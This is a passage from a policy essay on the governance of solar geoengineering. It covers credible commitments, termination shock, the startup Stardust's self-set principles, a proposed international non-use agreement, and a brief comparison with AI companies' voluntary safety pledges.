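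Stilz doesn't claim that states could create such a body now. In the meantime, Oceania could offer binding arbitration to any country that blames it for a drought, much as the shepherd should offer the traveller a judge before she reaches for her stick.

### Promises that one side can take back

Suppose Oceania promises to stop spraying if rainfall in the farmer's region drops by a tenth, but keeps the power to cancel the promise. Rainfall then drops by a tenth. Whether the spraying stops depends on what Oceania wants that week, as it would have without the promise. The farmer has learned what Oceania intended when it made the promise, and he can accuse it of bad faith if it keeps spraying. But when he decides whether to drill a well, he still has to guess what Oceania will want in the future.

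Economists call a commitment credible if the actor will have good reason to keep it when the time comes. Suppose that when Oceania is due to stop spraying, continuing would be worth $5 billion to it, and breaking its word would cost it $1 billion in lost goodwill. Everyone can predict that it will continue. If it had also deposited $6 billion with an outside panel, which would pay the money to the affected countries after a breach, continuing would cost it $7 billion in total, so it would have good reason to stop.

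The deposit has to be large enough for the day the promise falls due, and with spraying, that becomes harder to arrange every year.

### Why stopping gets harder

Spraying hides warming but doesn't remove its cause, carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. More of it may build up while the flights continue, so termination shock, the rapid warming after a sudden stop, becomes a bigger danger over time.

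Suppose spraying hides 1°C of warming, which would take forty years to build up at a quarter of a degree per decade. If three-quarters of it came back within ten years of an abrupt stop, people and crops would face thirty years' warming in a decade, on top of any warming from new emissions. Oceania could avoid this by cutting the dose each year by a fortieth of its original size. But a promise to stop this way would commit it to another forty years of flights, which later governments would have to pay for.

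After forty years of spraying, a sudden halt would endanger the farmer too, so no sensible panel would order one, and Oceania would know this. *The Strange and Totally Real Plan to Blot Out the Sun* (Mathiesen and Hiar, 2025) reports a warning from Janos Pasztor, a former UN climate official, that whoever controls the spraying could use this danger for "extortion". The dependence could last a century or more, because the spraying could not safely stop until someone had removed a vast amount of carbon dioxide from the air.

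Handing the programme over is safer than stopping it. The particles take months to fall, so another operator could take over in that time if it had suitable aircraft and knew how to make the material. A first mover that planned to hand it over would train other countries' crews from the start and let them manufacture the particles.

An early end date also helps, but natural swings in regional climate could mask the effects of spraying for years or even decades (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026, *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements*). A five-year trial might be short enough to stop safely but too short to show whether it had harmed the farmer's rain. Any decision to extend it would therefore rest mostly on models, which is another reason why Oceania shouldn't be the one to decide.

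### Stardust's promise to wait

Waxman and Spector are two of the three founders of Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company that wants to sell governments a complete system for spraying. In October 2025 it announced a $60 million funding round, bringing its total funding to $75 million. The company isn't a first mover, because it hasn't deployed anything at scale, but it could sell its system to one.

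Stardust Solutions' chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says the company will take part in deployment only "under adequate governance led by governments". Meyer (2025) reports in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that Yedvab has also urged American politicians of both parties to regulate the technology soon, before somebody else tries it. He seems right that regulation is needed, since Just Security notes that no American statute deals specifically with deliberate sunlight reflection.

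However, Meyer found nothing in Stardust's documents about which governments would have to agree, or how many. Yedvab's ideal is a multilateral coalition that includes the United States. But Hiar (2026) reports in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* that the company's leaders have consistently said a national government would have to find the technology safe and necessary. If one government is enough, the spraying would still be unilateral, because no other country would have to agree. Pasztor, who advised Stardust until mid-2025, told Meyer that nobody could stop the United States from spraying alone.

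Stardust also decides for itself when its assurances expire. In February 2026, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported Yedvab as saying that the company would do no outdoor testing for now. By April, Marianna Linz of Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on spraying, was referring to contained outdoor experiments that would supposedly begin that month. Starting them would not have broken Stardust's promise, because "for now" let the company choose the timing.

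The company's 2023 investor presentation described "global full-scale deployment" as early as 2035, with expected revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Hiar (2026) reports in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* that the company says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking. Even if that is true, its investors will probably make money only if governments buy the system. On the old figures, each year of delay would have cost the company twenty times the money it had raised by 2025. David Keith, who supports research on spraying and founded a carbon-capture company, thinks firms should stay out of this field because they tend to overstate the benefits of what they sell and understate the risks.

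Yedvab responds to the worry about extortion by saying that governments already have ways to stop contractors from overcharging. But these work best when a government can cancel the order or find another supplier. Termination shock would make cancelling dangerous, and a patent could rule out other suppliers. Pasztor therefore advised Stardust to consider opening its patents to everyone, as Volvo did with its seat belt. SRM360, which publishes information about sunlight reflection, says governments could buy the rights or the investors could give them away. Stardust welcomed the recommendations, but signing a binding licence before its first sale, while governments could still refuse to buy, would be a much stronger sign of good faith.

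### Performed governance

In April 2026, Stardust published guiding principles, which it described as a voluntary code of conduct, along with the paper by Waxman and colleagues. Waxman and colleagues call for particles that are safe for people and wildlife, a dose that operators can raise and lower gradually, and monitoring that lets operators adjust the dose within about a month. They also say that regulation is the responsibility of governments and needs international cooperation.

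The Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG) calls Stardust's rules for itself "performed governance". *The Danger of Performed Governance in SRM* points out that the company wrote them after years of work, gave nobody the power to check whether it follows them, and was still keeping its particle secret. DSG worries mainly that people will ask whether Stardust meets its own standards instead of who should set them.

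In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Yedvab defends the documents, saying that governments need to know what a safe system would look like before they can decide whether to use one, and that he wants criticism and outside validation. In a letter to colleagues, Stardust (2026) said it was publishing the principles so that the public and scientists could "hold us accountable to them".

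In May, Stardust answered part of the charge by revealing that its particles are amorphous silica spheres half a micrometre across and releasing six papers that had not yet been peer-reviewed. In *Reading the Signals*, written for DSG, Thompson (2026) welcomes this and notes that the company's own policy paper calls deployment premature. The release also included a plan for how states might coordinate their spraying, but Thompson objects that the plan relies on a type of particle Stardust could supply and a tagging method the company is trying to patent.

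Stardust is now much better at sharing information, but it still has no outside judge. If it breaks a principle, anyone can point that out, but nobody can fine it or make it stop. DSG and several partners are building a platform with independent standards for research. Membership will be voluntary, but no company could rewrite the standards on its own.

In December, Kushnir and three co-authors acknowledged in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that the world hasn't decided whether to use the technology. They suggest that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would need. That may be true, but if a company's product becomes part of the evidence, someone outside the company should collect and interpret the measurements.

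### Pledges by AI developers

DSG says self-governance has failed to earn lasting public trust in artificial intelligence too. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This condition reflects the familiar worry that a company that pauses alone will be overtaken by a less careful one.

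The new policy is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, from which outsiders may learn more than they did from the old pledge. Anthropic has also since paused some work without having promised to. In August it said it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*), and in November it announced the delay to its next major model. Withdrawing the pledge openly was also more honest than keeping one it no longer meant to honour. But anyone who had relied on the pledge could not enforce it and had no say in whether Anthropic dropped it.

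On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who can publish bad news would be a real gain, but a company that ignored the auditor would risk little more than embarrassment.

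Earlier in the month, OpenAI had asked for more than this when it called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A company that asks for a law may hope to shape it in its own favour, but it couldn't repeal the law by itself, and outsiders could plan on that basis.

### Will governments behave better afterwards?

In *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, the philosopher Britta Clark argues that both sides of the debate make inconsistent assumptions about politics. Her paper is about research, but her objection also applies to deployment.

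Defenders of spraying usually begin by arguing that governments won't cut emissions fast enough, that the poor will suffer most, and that spraying could spare them some of the harm. They then tend to assume that the same governments will spray responsibly and keep cutting emissions. Hourdequin made a similar complaint about Horton and Keith, asking why countries that neglect the poor now would put them first when they spray. Clark thinks Horton and Keith can answer this, because they claim only that the poor would benefit as a by-product of rich countries' self-interest. She finds it harder to answer another version of the complaint, that rich countries acting only in their own interest will probably cut emissions even more slowly once spraying has reduced the damage they can see.

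Critics of spraying are also inconsistent about what governments can do. Clark quotes the academics who proposed a ban in 2022. They wrote that the current world order "seems unfit" to control spraying fairly, but also that decarbonisation is feasible "if the right steps are taken". If governments can transform the world's energy supply quickly and fairly, it is hard to see why they couldn't manage spraying responsibly too.

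Critics could reply that spraying would make governments behave worse, by hiding the damage that pushes them to act. Clark finds this plausible but unproven. Some research suggests that hearing about such a drastic measure makes people more willing to cut emissions, and fewer disasters would leave more money for doing so. A better reply may be that a country can cut its own emissions without anyone's agreement, but countries that share a climate have to agree on how much to cool it.

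Clark suggests that both sides assume powerful people will keep pursuing what they see as their interests. She imagines ten people who need a dam to hold back a flood, five of whom won't help. If those five just sit and drink coffee, the others should build it without them. But if the five will steal the materials at night, the others may be better off preparing for the flood.

On Clark's assumption, the choice is between two bad futures, and she doesn't say which is better. Without research, emissions fall too slowly and nobody has a quick way to relieve the heat. With research, emissions fall even more slowly, rich countries choose the temperature that suits them, and the risks of conflict and termination shock rise, but some relief is possible.

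If she is right, Oceania should design its programme assuming that the president's successors will care as little about the farmer as today's high emitters care about Oceania. A deposit held abroad would restrain them even if they lacked the president's good intentions.

Clark adds that the powerful can't use her assumption to excuse themselves. The head of an oil company can't treat the bad behaviour of oil companies as a fact she has to work around, because she is partly responsible for it. By the same reasoning, a government that blocks talks on common rules can't cite the lack of rules to justify going first.

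### Agreeing not to deploy

The proposed International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering would have states make common rules before anyone sprays. Frank Biermann and colleagues set it out in *Solar Geoengineering: The Case for an International Non-Use Agreement* (2022). Governments would commit to five things:

- no public funding to develop the technology
- no outdoor experiments on their territory
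- no patents for it
- no deployment, even of technology that others have developed
- opposition to making it a policy option in international institutions

Almost 600 academics signed a letter in support. They argue that nobody understands the risks well enough, that the prospect of a quick fix weakens efforts to cut emissions, and that no existing institution could control spraying fairly.

The proposal does well on the tests above. States would agree to it before anyone depended on the cooling, so there would be no termination shock, and without patents a company like Stardust would have much less to gain. States that promise to hold back impose no new duty on outsiders, so they don't need authority over them. Ocean fertilisation, which adds iron to seawater so that plankton absorb more carbon, is a partial precedent. Deutsche Welle reports that rules adopted in 2013 allow research but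 not commercial use, and that several start-ups had been planning to sell credits for it.

Supporters of the agreement saw Stardust's funding as a predictable result of taking solar geoengineering seriously. Hulme (2025), in *Solar geoengineering for profit*, notes that advocates of the idea were dismayed and asks why they were surprised.

The usual reply is that governments that would have sprayed cautiously would sign such an agreement and keep to it, leaving only less careful governments to spray. Thompson similarly thinks that research bans drive the work underground. Make Sunsets, the company that releases sulphur dioxide from balloons, has also carried on despite Mexico's ban. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that it has 13 months of cash left.

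But a few balloons can't cool the planet. In 2023, a panel advising the Pentagon dismissed the idea that a rogue state or billionaire could spray in secret, because it would take hundreds of flights, which countries with strong air forces could stop. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. An agreement might therefore work if it bound the major powers.

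Those states are also the hardest to bind. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly pursue geoengineering for strategic advantage. In 2024, the UN Environment Assembly failed for the second time to agree even on a group of experts to study it. Meanwhile, the field is growing. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes an October summit of more than 250 people, who were still deeply divided over governance and deployment.

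Oceania has a different complaint. If high emitters agreed never to allow spraying, they would be choosing for the islanders as well as for themselves. The agreement could partly meet this objection by letting a qualified majority of the kind Stilz describes lift the ban.

Both approaches would then leave the final decision to a common body, but they would differ in who is harmed while states can't agree. A deadlock harms people exposed to the heat if there is a ban, and people whose rain has failed if a programme is already running. In the second case, the first mover has little to lose by letting the talks drag on. An end date that only others can extend would give Oceania a reason to hurry, as long as the date came early enough that the flights could still safely stop.
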